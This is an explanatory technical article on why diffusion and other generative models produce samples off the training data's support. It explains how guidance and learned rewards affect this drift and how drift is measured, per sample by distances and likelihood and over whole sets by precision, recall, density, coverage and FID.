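# Off-support generation: why generated samples drift from the training data, how the drift is measured, and what it does to learned rewards

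## Data support, diffusion guidance and learned rewards

A generative model learns from examples, such as photographs or recorded robot movements, and then produces new samples of the same kind. Off-support generation occurs when it produces a sample that the process behind the examples would never have produced, such as a face whose features run together or a planned path that goes through a wall. The problem matters most when someone steers the model towards a label or towards a high rating from a second network, because steering leads to samples that the model would seldom produce otherwise. The second network also learned from examples, so its ratings may mean little for samples unlike the ones it learned from.

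### Support, manifold and distance

The support of a probability distribution is the smallest closed set that holds all of its probability. Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, define it formally as the intersection of all closed sets with probability 1. When we have a formula for the distribution, we can usually determine its support from the formula. For real data, we have only a finite sample, so we must infer where the support ends between and beyond the sampled points.

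Cao, Wu and Chandramoorthy (2026), in *On the Robustness of Distribution Support under Diffusion Guidance*, ran some of their simulations on a distribution over three separate discs in the plane. One disc has radius 0.7 around the point (−1.5, 0.5), one has radius 1.2 around (0.2, 3) and one has radius 1.5 around (2.5, −0.5). A sample is equally likely to come from each disc, and all points within a disc are equally likely. The mean of the distribution, (0.4, 1), lies in the gap between the discs, so it is off the support. Its off-support deviation, the distance to the nearest point of the support, is about 0.81.

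A generator can change how often each disc comes up without producing samples outside the discs. If it puts 90% of its samples into the largest disc, it has shifted the distribution badly, but every sample still has a deviation of zero because the original distribution could have produced it. Similarly, if the smallest disc had held only one draw in a thousand in the original distribution, a sample from it would be rare but still within the support. In practice, rare samples are easy to confuse with off-support ones. A training set of 500 points would have about a 61% chance of containing none from the small disc, and nobody could then tell that disc from the gap using the training set alone.

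A greyscale picture of 64 by 64 pixels is a list of 4,096 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Nearly every point in that space looks like static. The manifold hypothesis is the assumption that real data lie on or near a curved surface of far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) gives a case where the dimension is roughly known. It uses 698 pictures of a sculpted face in which only the camera position (two numbers) and the lighting (one number) vary, so the dimension should be 3. Eight estimation methods gave values from 3.5 to 25.7, which are all too high but far below 4,096. For the varied photographs of ImageNet, a standard research collection, *MGPO* (2026) cites estimates of 26 to 43.

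Treating the data as a single smooth surface is a simplification. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) warns that the field uses the word "manifold" loosely, and *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) cites evidence that different classes of image lie on separate surfaces with gaps between them, like the discs. Blending two photographs pixel by pixel usually gives an implausible image for the same reason that the average of the three discs falls in the gap. A surface has no thickness, so the slightest numerical error takes a sample off it, and the distance from the surface is what matters.

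Sometimes a researcher knows only the flat subspace that contains the data. *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion* (Yuan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) measures deviation as the distance to this subspace, using simulated data with 16 dimensions of real variation inside a 64-dimensional space. This distance captures any departure from the support because the data follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution that fills the whole subspace. With other data, a sample could lie in the subspace but far from anything in the training set, and still have a measured deviation of zero.

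### When every output has some probability

A Gaussian density gets very small far from its centre but never reaches zero. Its support is therefore the whole space, and strictly speaking no sample can fall outside it. The same is true of any model that spreads a density over the full space, and *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models* (2022) points out that such a model contradicts the manifold hypothesis.

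Language models raise the same difficulty. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, and the last step of its computation, the softmax, turns any finite scores into probabilities above zero. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) notes that every finite string therefore has some probability, but that many correct answers are so improbable that no realistic amount of sampling will find them. The paper instead counts a question as within a model's reach if the chance of a correct answer on one attempt exceeds some small ε. Whether an experiment finds a correct answer then depends on the number of attempts. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, a run of 1,024 attempts turns up a correct answer only about one time in ten.

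Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, make the threshold depend on the answer's length. They count an answer as on the model's support if its probability shrinks at most polynomially as its length N grows, and as off it if the model does hardly better than blind guessing. Blind guessing from a vocabulary of k tokens produces a particular N-token answer with probability k^(−N), or about 1 in 10^94 for a 20-token answer and a vocabulary of 50,000.

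These thresholds concern what the model itself is likely to write. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, instead consider the support of the text the model learned from. They treat a language model as a mixture of the true distribution of next words, which has most of the weight, and a nearly uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary, which protects the model from an infinite penalty when an unexpected word appears. A word that is possible only under the nearly uniform distribution is off the support of real text. One such word can ruin everything after it. They show this with a simple model that predicts each word from the previous four. Once it draws a word that never followed those four in training, it has no counts for the new context, and the rest is gibberish. The mixture is an idealisation, since nobody knows which words have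 a true probability of exactly zero.

For Gaussians and language models, "off-support" has to mean either very low density or a large distance from the observed data. These criteria can differ, since a point at the edge of a broad cluster may have low density but plenty of data nearby.

### How a diffusion model makes a sample

Most research on drift concerns diffusion models. *An Overview of Diffusion Models* (Chen, Mei et al., 2024) describes their forward process, which adds noise to data, and their backward process, which starts from noise and removes it to generate new data.

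The forward process takes a training sample, shrinks it a little and adds a little Gaussian noise, over and over. In the version that Cao and colleagues use, the sample at time t is

x_t = e^(−t) × clean sample + √(1 − e^(−2t)) × noise.

By t = 5 less than 1% of the original signal is left.

Next, a neural network learns the score, which is the gradient of the log-density of the noised data. Put less formally, it is the direction in which noised data become denser fastest. Nobody knows that density, but training does not require it. The computer added the noise itself, so it has the right answer on file, and a network that learns to predict the noise learns the score along with it. An exact network would compute

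score at x_t = (e^(−t) × average clean sample − x_t) / (1 − e^(−2t)),

where the average runs over all the clean samples that could have turned into x_t, each weighted by how probable it is. The score therefore points from the noisy sample towards a best guess at the clean one. With the three discs, the best guess under heavy noise is close to (0.4, 1), in the gap. As the noise falls, one disc becomes much more probable than the others and the guess moves into it.

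The sampler starts from pure noise, takes a small step in the direction given by the score, recomputes the score and repeats, often for hundreds of steps. The two standard samplers are DDIM, which is deterministic, and DDPM, which adds fresh noise at every step. Flow models are closely related, but they learn a velocity that carries noise to data and follow that instead of the score.

If run exactly, the backward process ends at the data distribution. A practical sampler only approximates this process. It uses a network's estimate of the score, which differs from the exact score by the score error, and it moves in finite steps. It also starts from a plain Gaussian instead of the true distribution of fully noised data, and it usually stops slightly early to avoid numerical trouble near the end. Each of these approximations can leave a sample slightly off the support, even without steering.

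### Steering with a label

Guidance adds a term to the score that steers samples towards something the user wants. When the target is a label, Bayes' rule gives this term as the gradient of log p(label | x_t), the log-probability of the label given the noisy sample. Adding it to the unconditional score gives the score of the data with that label. Classifier guidance trains a separate classifier on noisy samples to provide this gradient, and multiplies it by a guidance strength γ before adding it.

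Classifier-free guidance does without the classifier. The model learns both a conditional score, with the label as an input, and an unconditional score without it, and the difference between the two stands in for the classifier's gradient. Substituting that difference gives

guided score = γ × conditional score + (1 − γ) × unconditional score.

*Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026) uses the same formula with ω in place of γ. At γ = 0 the sampler does not use the label, and at γ = 1 it does ordinary conditional sampling. Above 1 the weight on the unconditional score is negative, so the result extrapolates past the conditional score. For example, γ = 4 gives four times the conditional score minus three times the unconditional one. Some papers write w for the amount above 1, so that γ = 1 + w. Practitioners like values above 1 because the samples match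 the label more closely and often look better, though they are usually less varied and have oversaturated colours.

Guidance with γ above 1 is meant to shift samples away from the data's frequencies, but it can also push them off the support unintentionally. *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (Lee and Lee, 2026) makes the same distinction in practical terms. It calls a failure graceful if a user asks for one species of bird and gets a realistic picture of another, and catastrophic if the image collapses into distortion. In the three-disc example, a graceful failure is a sample that lands in the wrong disc, and a catastrophic failure is one that lands in the gap.

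### Learned rewards and their own training data

Users often want more of some quality that no label captures. A reward model is a network trained by supervised learning to predict such a quality as a single number. People or laboratory tests grade a set of samples, and the network learns to predict the grades. Yuan and colleagues model each grade as the true reward plus random noise, and define the learned reward as the function that predicts the grades with the least error. For language models, people more often compare two answers to the same prompt, and training pushes the network to give the preferred answer the higher number. That number scores the whole answer. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which every token before the last earns zero reward.

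In a diffusion model, the gradient of the learned reward can replace the classifier's gradient during sampling. With language models, developers more often retrain the generator. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) gives the standard objective as the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, which penalises moving away from that model. The distribution that maximises this objective is the original distribution reweighted in proportion to exp(reward/β). With λ = 1/β, the weight is exp(λ × reward). This is the reward tilt, which is also the usual stated target of reward guidance in diffusion models.

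The exponential of a finite number is finite and never zero, so the tilt leaves the support unchanged. A sampler that drew exactly from the tilted distribution could not leave the support at any λ. This guarantee is weaker for a language model, because its support includes every possible answer and a large λ can make extremely improbable answers much more likely.

Steering by reward involves both the generator's training set and the graded set used to train the reward network, which people easily forget. Yuan and colleagues steered Stable Diffusion v1.5, an image generator trained on LAION, a vast collection of captioned pictures from the web. They trained their reward network on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. One of their prompts asked for an astronaut on horseback. Astronauts are common in web pictures but absent from CIFAR-10, so an image can fall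 well within the generator's training data but outside the reward network's. Its rating can then be worthless even if its off-support deviation is zero. The reverse happens when the graded set contains material missing from the generator's training data. Even when both sets come from the same population, as the theory of Yuan and colleagues assumes, the graded set is normally far smaller and leaves more of the support thinly covered.

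### The dispute over the cause of drift

Researchers largely agree that strong guidance often comes with distorted images, but they disagree about why. *Probability-Conserving Flow Guidance* (2026) attributes the distortion to classifier-free guidance itself. In its account, the conditional and unconditional fields differ, so combining them bends the sampling path and samples leave the manifold that the model learned. *CACFG* (2026) attributes a similar view to Chung and colleagues, who see the problem as extrapolation beyond both of the network's outputs.

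Cao and colleagues instead attribute the drift to score error and coarse steps. They prove that, under conditions on the shape of the support, guided samples end on the requested support if the scores are exact and the steps are fine enough. Lee and Lee point specifically to error in the estimate of the clean image, which many methods use to compute their guidance. *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025) summarises a result by Chidambaram and colleagues that, in one dimension, even a small score error sends samples far off the support once guidance is strong enough.

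These positions are closer than they sound, because guidance can amplify an error that it did not create. The classifier-free formula multiplies by γ any error that the two learned scores do not share. Experiments could settle the remaining disagreement, which is whether drift at a high γ fades as the network improves and the steps shrink. Some forms of guidance can instead reduce drift. In a toy problem in *Saddle-Free Guidance* (2025), steering a model away from a weaker version of itself removed outliers but also some variety. *CACFG* cites an explanation from Karras and colleagues: a network of limited capacity spreads too much probability over regions where data are sparse, the unconditional model does so more than the conditional one, and the contrast between them pulls samples back towards the data.

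## Measuring how far a single sample lies from the data

To see whether drift fades as a network improves, experimenters need to measure how far each sample lies from the data. Precision, recall and FID (the Fréchet inception distance) describe whole sets of samples, but a distance for each sample shows which ones drifted and by how much.

### With a known support or subspace

Let K be the support of the data. In symbols, the off-support deviation of a sample x is

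dist(x, K) = the smallest value of ‖x − y‖ over all points y in K,

where ‖x − y‖ is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance. In a simulation this distance is usually easy to compute. For one of the three discs, it is the distance to the disc's centre minus the radius, or zero if the subtraction gives a negative number. For all three together, it is the smallest of the three results.

A researcher who knows only the subspace that contains the data can measure the perpendicular distance from x to that subspace. Suppose the data fill the segment from 0 to 1 on the horizontal axis of the plane, so the subspace is the whole axis. The points (0.5, 0.3), above the middle of the segment, and (1.3, 0), on the axis beyond its end, are both 0.3 from the support. The perpendicular distance is 0.3 for the first point but 0 for the second, so it misses extrapolation along the subspace. Yuan and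 colleagues use this distance and track movement within the subspace separately, as distribution shift. They need both measures because part of their reward grows along a direction inside the subspace, so asking for a higher reward moves samples in that direction.

The nearest point of K also shows which way a sample drifted. Shen, Hsieh and He (2026), in *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models*, assume that the data lie on a smooth surface and use the standard fact that the gradient of half the squared distance equals x minus its nearest point. Moving against this gradient therefore leads straight back to the data. This holds only within the surface's reach, the largest distance such that every point closer than this to the surface has a single nearest point. A circle of radius 1 has a reach of 1, since its centre is equally close to every point on it.

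### With only a training set

For photographs, nobody can compute dist(x, K). The simplest substitute is the distance from x to the nearest training example, which is never smaller than dist(x, K) because training examples belong to K. The perpendicular distance from x to the subspace is never larger than dist(x, K), because the subspace contains K. So dist(x, K) lies between these two distances, but the two can be far apart.

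Suppose there are eleven training points on the segment, at 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. A genuine new sample at (0.55, 0) is 0.05 from the nearest training point. The point (0.5, 0.03) is off the support but only 0.03 from a training point, so it looks closer to the data than the genuine sample does. More data would narrow the gaps between training points, but very slowly in high dimensions. As Shen and colleagues note, the gaps between N samples from a k-dimensional surface shrink roughly as N^(−1/k). At 26 dimensions, the lowest of the estimates for ImageNet, halving the gaps takes 2^26 (about 67 million) times as much data.

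A raw distance therefore means little without the distances of real samples for comparison. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) sets the threshold so that about 95% of real data pass, which requires no examples of bad samples. It uses the distance to the k-th nearest training example, which keeps a single odd training image from making its surroundings look normal. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) calibrates the threshold by computing this distance for each of n reference samples, sorting the results, and taking the one in position n(1 − α), where α is the share of real samples that the user is willing to flag by mistake. With 10,000 reference samples and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 9,500th smallest distance. Held-out samples are a safer reference because a network may have overfitted its training images and packed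 them unusually close together, which would make the threshold too strict for new real ones.

In the segment example, held-out samples have nearest-neighbour distances spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, so the 95% threshold is 0.0475. The test flags both (0.5, 0.3) and (1.3, 0), the extrapolation that the perpendicular distance missed. It passes (0.5, 0.03) because no calibration can make it detect drift smaller than the gaps in the data. It also gives a perfect result to a generator that only copies its training set.

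### Pixels or features

A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, three for each pixel. If the values run from 0 to 1, adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each leaves the image looking unchanged. But the squared changes add up, so the noise moves the image by about 0.01 × √196,608 ≈ 4.4 in Euclidean distance. Brightening the whole image by 0.01 moves it about as far, and so does turning six or seven black pixels white.

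If the data lie on a thin surface, nearly all of that noise points away from it. Even if the surface has 43 dimensions, the highest of the ImageNet estimates, the noise along it would be only about 0.01 × √43 ≈ 0.07, so the off-support deviation is also about 4.4. That figure is correct by definition, but it has little to do with what people notice in a picture.

For this reason researchers often compare features instead of pixels. Features are numbers that a trained network computes from an image, and images with similar content tend to have similar features. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* measures distances between feature vectors after scaling each one to length 1. But the network discards information, so two images that differ only in the discarded details have the same features, and a sample can be at distance zero from the data without being on the support.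 If a network recognises faces mainly by their texture, for example, a face with its eyes at different heights might have features close to those of real faces. Features may also be arbitrary for an image unlike any the network was trained on.

### Mahalanobis distance and local averages

Nearest-neighbour methods have to store the examples and search through them. The Mahalanobis distance needs only the mean μ of the data and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each value varies and how the values vary together:

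d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

In one dimension, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations between a sample and the mean. In several dimensions, it gives more weight to deviations in directions where the data vary little. It can therefore identify a person whose height and weight are each common but rarely occur together.

The Mahalanobis distance works well for data in a single oval cluster but can fail badly for other shapes. In the three-disc example, the mean, (0.4, 1), lies in the gap but has a distance of 0, while the centre of the smallest disc, which is on the support, has a distance of about 1.3. The distance also requires the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ, which does not exist for data on the horizontal segment because the vertical variance is zero. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* warns that computing the inverse can be numerically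 unstable even when it exists. For raw colour images of 256 by 256 pixels, Σ would have about 39 billion entries, which is another reason to use features.

Song and Itti (2025), in *Riemannian-Geometric Fingerprints of Generative Models*, find the k real images closest to a generated one, average them, and subtract the average from the generated image. The average stands in for the nearest point on the data manifold, so the difference estimates how far the generated image lies from the manifold and in which direction.

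When data lie on a curved surface, a plain average of a sample's neighbours introduces an error. Suppose the data lie on a circle of radius 1, and a sample on the circle has one neighbour 30 degrees to either side. The average of the neighbours falls inside the circle, so the sample appears to be 0.13 away from the data. Song and Itti reduce this error by averaging along the surface. They train a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs the image from that code. They measure a path between two codes by the length, in pixel space, of the corresponding path of reconstructed images.

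The experiment used these differences to identify which of 27 model architectures had produced an image, and they did this better than existing methods. Each architecture evidently leaves a consistent trace in its samples. The experiment did not test whether the length of the difference accurately measures a sample's distance from the data. When the neighbours come from separate clusters, their average may itself fall in a gap between the clusters.

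### How far a network moves its input

A diffusion model's denoiser can estimate a sample's distance from the data without searching the training set. Shen and colleagues use a forward process that adds noise of variance t without shrinking the sample, so the best guess at the clean version of a noisy sample x is x + t × score. If t is small, this guess lies close to the nearest point of the support. The denoiser then moves (0.5, 0.3) to about (0.5, 0) and (1.3, 0) to about (1, 0), so the length of the move, t × ‖score‖, is about 0.3 in both cases. Shen and colleagues also tracked real networks during training and found that the learned score quickly aligned with the direction to the nearest point, well before the networks began to memorise training examples. Even a rough score network can therefore point towards the data.

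*Is your uncertainty map wrong, or is its target?* (2026) tested a residual of this kind in two toy problems with a known manifold. Moving a point perpendicularly off the manifold raised the residual 4.54-fold in one problem and 2.79-fold in the other, and the values for points on and off the manifold did not overlap. The paper also used a denoiser on real data to map where a reconstruction was likely to be wrong. When the input lay far from the learned manifold, the map's correlation with the actual error was 0.004. A denoiser's output is therefore most informative near the data and can become useless where drift is severe.

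The measurement is also less reliable when the denoiser belongs to the same model that generated the sample, because it measures the distance to the surface that the model learned. If the model has wrongly learned to treat a distorted hand as clean, it will produce such hands and its denoiser will leave them unchanged. A denoiser from a separately trained model is a better check, though it may make the same mistake if it was trained on the same data.

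*Blind Image Restoration via Merging the Manifold Hypothesis, Kernel Method* (2025) trains a network to predict an image's distance from the manifold of clean images directly, and restores a corrupted image by moving it down the gradient of that distance. In *A Non-Adversarial Approach to Idempotent Generative Modelling*, Al-Jaff, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) measure distance by how far an idempotent network f moves its input, ‖x − f(x)‖. Running an idempotent network twice gives the same result as running it once. They train theirs to return real samples unchanged and to turn random noise into samples that resemble the data. For each real sample, the training also finds the closest sample in a generated batch and pulls it nearer, so that the generated samples cover all of the data.

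This training doesn't require the network to choose the nearest point. A network that sent every corrupted image to a distant real one would satisfy the same two conditions. But Al-Jaff and colleagues found that, for data shaped like two interlocking half-moons, the network moved nearby points roughly to their nearest position on the data, except near the tips of the moons, where a slight displacement could send a point to the other moon. They speculate that neural networks tend to learn smooth functions and that smoothness favours short moves. With handwritten digits, the network restored a damaged 9 as a 4, and an older type of idempotent network restored it as a 3.

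Such mistakes inflate the measured distance. If f(x) lies on the support, the move from x to f(x) is at least as long as dist(x, K), which is by definition the length of the shortest such move. The measured distance can be too small only if f(x) is off the support. In the extreme case, a network that returned every input unchanged would assign every sample a distance of zero.

### The likelihood paradox

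Many generative models can compute a density, usually called the likelihood, for any image, and images with low density can be treated as off the data. *Temporal Alignment Guidance* (2025) defines drift this way for partly denoised samples. Added noise gives every point some density, so the paper uses a threshold ε_t and counts a sample as off the manifold at time t if the density of noised data at that point is below ε_t. This definition is sound for the true density, but in practice only a model's estimate is available, and estimated densities often rank images in the wrong order.

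Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, were among the first to report this. They trained Glow, a flow model, on CIFAR-10 and then computed its likelihood for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. A flow of this type maps each image x to a code z with a known Gaussian density, and corrects for how much the map stretches space around x:

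log p(x) = log p(z) + log |determinant of the map's Jacobian at x|.

The results are in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. Glow, which was trained on CIFAR-10, averaged 3.464 on the CIFAR-10 test images and 2.389 on the images of house numbers. Each image has 3,072 values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits. Glow therefore gave a typical house-number image a density about 2^3,300 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 test image.

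A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing also gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing (1.833 bits against 2.958, where fewer bits mean higher likelihood), and two other kinds of model, PixelCNN and a VAE, showed the same effect. The effect did not hold in reverse, since a model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 the lower likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected the stretching term, but the effect persisted when they forced that term to be the same for every image. The model trained on CIFAR-10 never generated a house number, even though it gave house numbers the higher likelihood.

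Diffusion models can also assign high likelihood to images unlike their training data. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) built a sampler that steers samples toward high density in the later stages of denoising. They compared its CIFAR-10 images with 512 ordinary samples at each of several noise levels, and no ordinary sample had a higher likelihood. The high-density images were mostly blurry. With larger models, they could also look like cartoons, although the training sets contained no cartoons. Blurring a real photograph of a face always raised its likelihood.

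Karczewski and colleagues also report a 97% correlation between likelihood and how much an image compresses as a PNG. Their 1,344 test images included heavily blurred ones, so blurring must account for part of the correlation. Their results suggest that pushing samples towards higher likelihood would be a poor way to correct drift, because it could replace distorted images with blurry ones.

Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, found that nearly every type of network they tried assigns higher density to simpler images. They ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by estimated density and by JPEG file size, smallest first. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.90 for PixelCNN++, 0.76 for a diffusion model and 0.73 for iGPT, which generates images pixel by pixel. The exception was DINOv2, a network built to learn features rather than generate images, whose density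 ranking was almost unrelated to those of most other models. When Lu and colleagues retrained iGPT on only the most complex training image, its ranking of the test images still had a correlation of about 0.95 with the original. An abundance of simple training images cannot explain this result, and Lu and colleagues do not claim to know the cause.

### Typicality and local dimension

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that samples do not come from the densest region. In a Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions and a standard deviation of 1 in each, the density is highest at the centre, but almost every sample lies about √3,072 ≈ 55 from it because a shell at that distance has far more volume than the region near the centre. The typical set consists of samples whose negative log-likelihood is close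 to the average, so an image can be atypical because its likelihood is too high.

The typicality test computes the average negative log-likelihood of a batch of images and compares it with the average over the training set. The threshold is based on how much this difference varies across batches repeatedly drawn from held-out data. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten. Because it missed most pairs, it is of little help in judging a single image. For Glow trained on CelebA faces, the test failed even on large batches of CIFAR images, because their likelihoods were almost the same as those of the faces. The test also uses only the average likelihood, so opposite faults can cancel. Blurring an image raises its likelihood and adding noise should lower it, so an image with the right amount of both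 could pass as typical.

Other researchers dispute that typicality is the explanation. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) summarises Le Lan and Dinh's objection that densities depend on how one records the data. If x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, its density is constant over that range. If one records x² instead, the density is highest near 0, though the data have not changed. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem attribute the paradox to the lower entropy of simple datasets.

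Kamkari and colleagues propose another explanation, based on local intrinsic dimension, which is the number of directions in which a sample can move while staying on the surface that the model has learned. For example, a model in three dimensions might put nearly all its probability on a flat sheet and 0.1% on a thin needle far away. The sheet has a standard deviation of 1 in two directions and 0.0001 in the third, while the needle has 1 in one direction and 0.0001 in the other two. The density is then ten times higher at the centre of the needle than at the centre of the sheet, but the needle has so little volume that only one sample in a thousand comes from it. On this account, house numbers would lie in a region like the needle, where density is high but the model rarely generates samples.

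They therefore flag an image if its likelihood is low, or if its likelihood is high but its local dimension is low. To estimate the dimension with a diffusion model, they add a little noise to the image many times and compute the score each time. At low noise the scores are roughly perpendicular to the surface, so subtracting the number of independent directions among them from the total number of dimensions gives the dimension of the surface. They use the training data to set a cutoff for what counts as a direction, because real scores are never exactly aligned.

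The table gives their results for diffusion models. Each figure is the probability that a measure ranks a random unfamiliar image as farther from the training data than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. To compute reconstruction error, we add noise to an image, have the model restore it, and compare the result with the original in another network's feature space.

| Measure | Trained on CIFAR-10, tested with SVHN | Trained on CIFAR-10, tested with CelebA | Trained on SVHN, tested with CIFAR-10 |
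|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.064 | 0.360 | 0.996 |
| Size of the score | 0.883 | 0.716 | 0.120 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.876 | 0.630 | 0.984 |
| Likelihood and local dimension | 0.944 | 0.648 | 0.996 |

Adding local dimension fixes likelihood's worst failure without worsening results where likelihood already worked. The comparison slightly favors this combination, because its figure assumes the best pair of thresholds, while the other measures use only one threshold. The size of the score did far worse than guessing for the model trained on house numbers. At very low noise, it is proportional to how far the denoiser moves an image, so denoiser distances may also be unreliable. Faces were hard for every measure. Images distorted by guidance may be even harder to detect, because their texture and complexity can be much like those of good images, whereas these tests used entirely different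 collections of pictures.

*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists several corrections to likelihood, such as comparing two models' likelihoods or allowing for an image's complexity, and notes that nearly all of them still reduce the evidence to one or a few numbers. A correction can also hurt detection where plain likelihood already works. In tests by Kamkari and colleagues, correcting for complexity raised a flow model's score for house numbers from 0.063 to 0.835, but lowered it from 0.987 to 0.771 in the reverse case.

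Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, keeps a bank of familiar images and distorts each new image before computing its likelihood, with stronger distortion for images that resemble the bank less. Familiar images then received higher likelihoods than unfamiliar ones, as they should. This order held even when the flow received meaningless noise in place of the image, which suggests that it came mostly from the comparison with stored examples.

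## Measuring drift over a whole set of samples

Developers usually compare generators by a single score computed over thousands of samples. Most of these scores compare a generated set with a real one in the feature space of a trained network. Several popular scores mix realism with variety, but only realism bears directly on off-support drift.

### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of generated samples that fall within the support of the real data. Recall is the share of real samples that fall within the support of the generator. Nobody knows either support for photographs, so Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, estimate both from samples:

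1. Compute features for equal numbers of real and generated images.
2. Around each real image, draw a ball that reaches its k-th nearest neighbour among the other real images.
3. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one ball.
4. For recall, draw the balls around the generated images instead and count the real images inside them.

They use k = 3 and 50,000 images of each kind.

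Suppose the real points lie at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line, a generator produces 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 8 and 9, and k = 2. The ball around each real point extends to its second-nearest real neighbour, so its radius is 2 for the end points and 1 for the others. Together the balls cover −2 to 6. Three of the five generated points fall inside, so precision is 0.6. That seems right, although a generated point at 5.9 would also have counted as inside.

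Recall is 1, even though the generator produces nothing between 0.8 and 8. The second-nearest generated neighbour of 8 is 0.8, so the ball around 8 has a radius of 7.2 and contains every real point except 0. Without the two stray samples, recall would be 0.4. *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) describes an extreme case in which a generator has memorised only the two training examples that are farthest apart. With k = 1, each ball reaches the other example, and precision and recall are both 1.

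### Density, coverage and the effect of one outlier

Adding one unusual real point at 12 raises precision from 0.6 to 1, although the generator has not changed. The new point's second-nearest neighbour is at 3, so its ball has a radius of 9 and stretches from 3 to 21, which covers the generated points 8 and 9.

Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, proposed two replacements. Density counts how many real balls each generated sample falls in:

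density = total count / (k × number of generated samples).

Coverage is the share of real points whose ball contains at least one generated sample. It uses balls only around real points, so stray generated samples cannot inflate it the way they inflate recall.

In the example, each of the three good samples lies in two balls, so density is 6 / (2 × 5) = 0.6. The outlier's ball also contains the generated samples at 8 and 9, which adds two to the count and raises density to 0.8. Coverage is 0.4 without the outlier, because only the balls around 0 and 1 contain generated samples. Adding the outlier raises it to 0.5, because the outlier counts as covered.

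| Score | Five real points | With the outlier at 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Recall | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Density | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Coverage | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Density therefore reduces the outlier's effect but doesn't remove it. It can also exceed 1, so samples that lie in many balls can make up for samples that lie in none. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2025) reports a bad case of this in images from ResFlow, a model trained on CIFAR-10. Their density was 2.47, compared with an expected 1 for a perfect generator. Of the 50,000 real images, 48,373 had no generated image in their balls, while four had more than 10,000 each. Those four were unusual images, including a camouflaged cat and a horse that seemed to have two legs. Limiting the size of the balls reduced the density to zero.

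A perfect generator does not always get a perfect score. Naeem and colleagues prove that, when the real and generated distributions are identical, density averages 1 and coverage approaches 1 − 1/2^k in large samples, or about 0.97 for k = 5. Precision has no such simple formula. Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Fault in Our Metrics*, scored 10,000 real ImageNet photographs as if a model had generated them and got a precision of only 0.51 with k = 1. Precision is hard to interpret without knowing k, since for one actual generator it rose from 0.52 to 0.95 when they increased k from 1 to 10.

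Large balls also hide small amounts of drift. Vashist and colleagues visibly distorted 5,000 photographs and compared them with the originals, and precision stayed at 1.00 at every level of distortion. The test favored the distorted images because each one's original was in the reference set, but it shows that the balls are wide compared with visible damage.

They also built a small example in which the balls cover a gap. Five real points lie at the corners of a regular pentagon, each at distance 1 from the centre. Neighbouring corners are about 1.18 apart, so with k = 1 all five balls contain the centre. A generated sample there counts as realistic and has the highest density in the whole set, although no real point is nearby.

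### Fréchet Inception Distance

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is the most widely used score for image generators. It needs only the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of each set's features, which come from Inception-v3, a network trained to recognise objects. With r for real and g for generated,

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^(1/2)),

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Lower is better. For a single feature this reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

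Generators with different faults can have the same FID. Suppose a feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 in real images. A generator with a mean of 1 and the same standard deviation has an FID of 1, perhaps only because it produces more dogs and fewer cats. A generator with the right mean but a standard deviation of 1 has lost variety, and its FID is also 1. A generator with the right mean but a standard deviation of 3 has an FID of 1 too, and it may be producing samples far outside the data.

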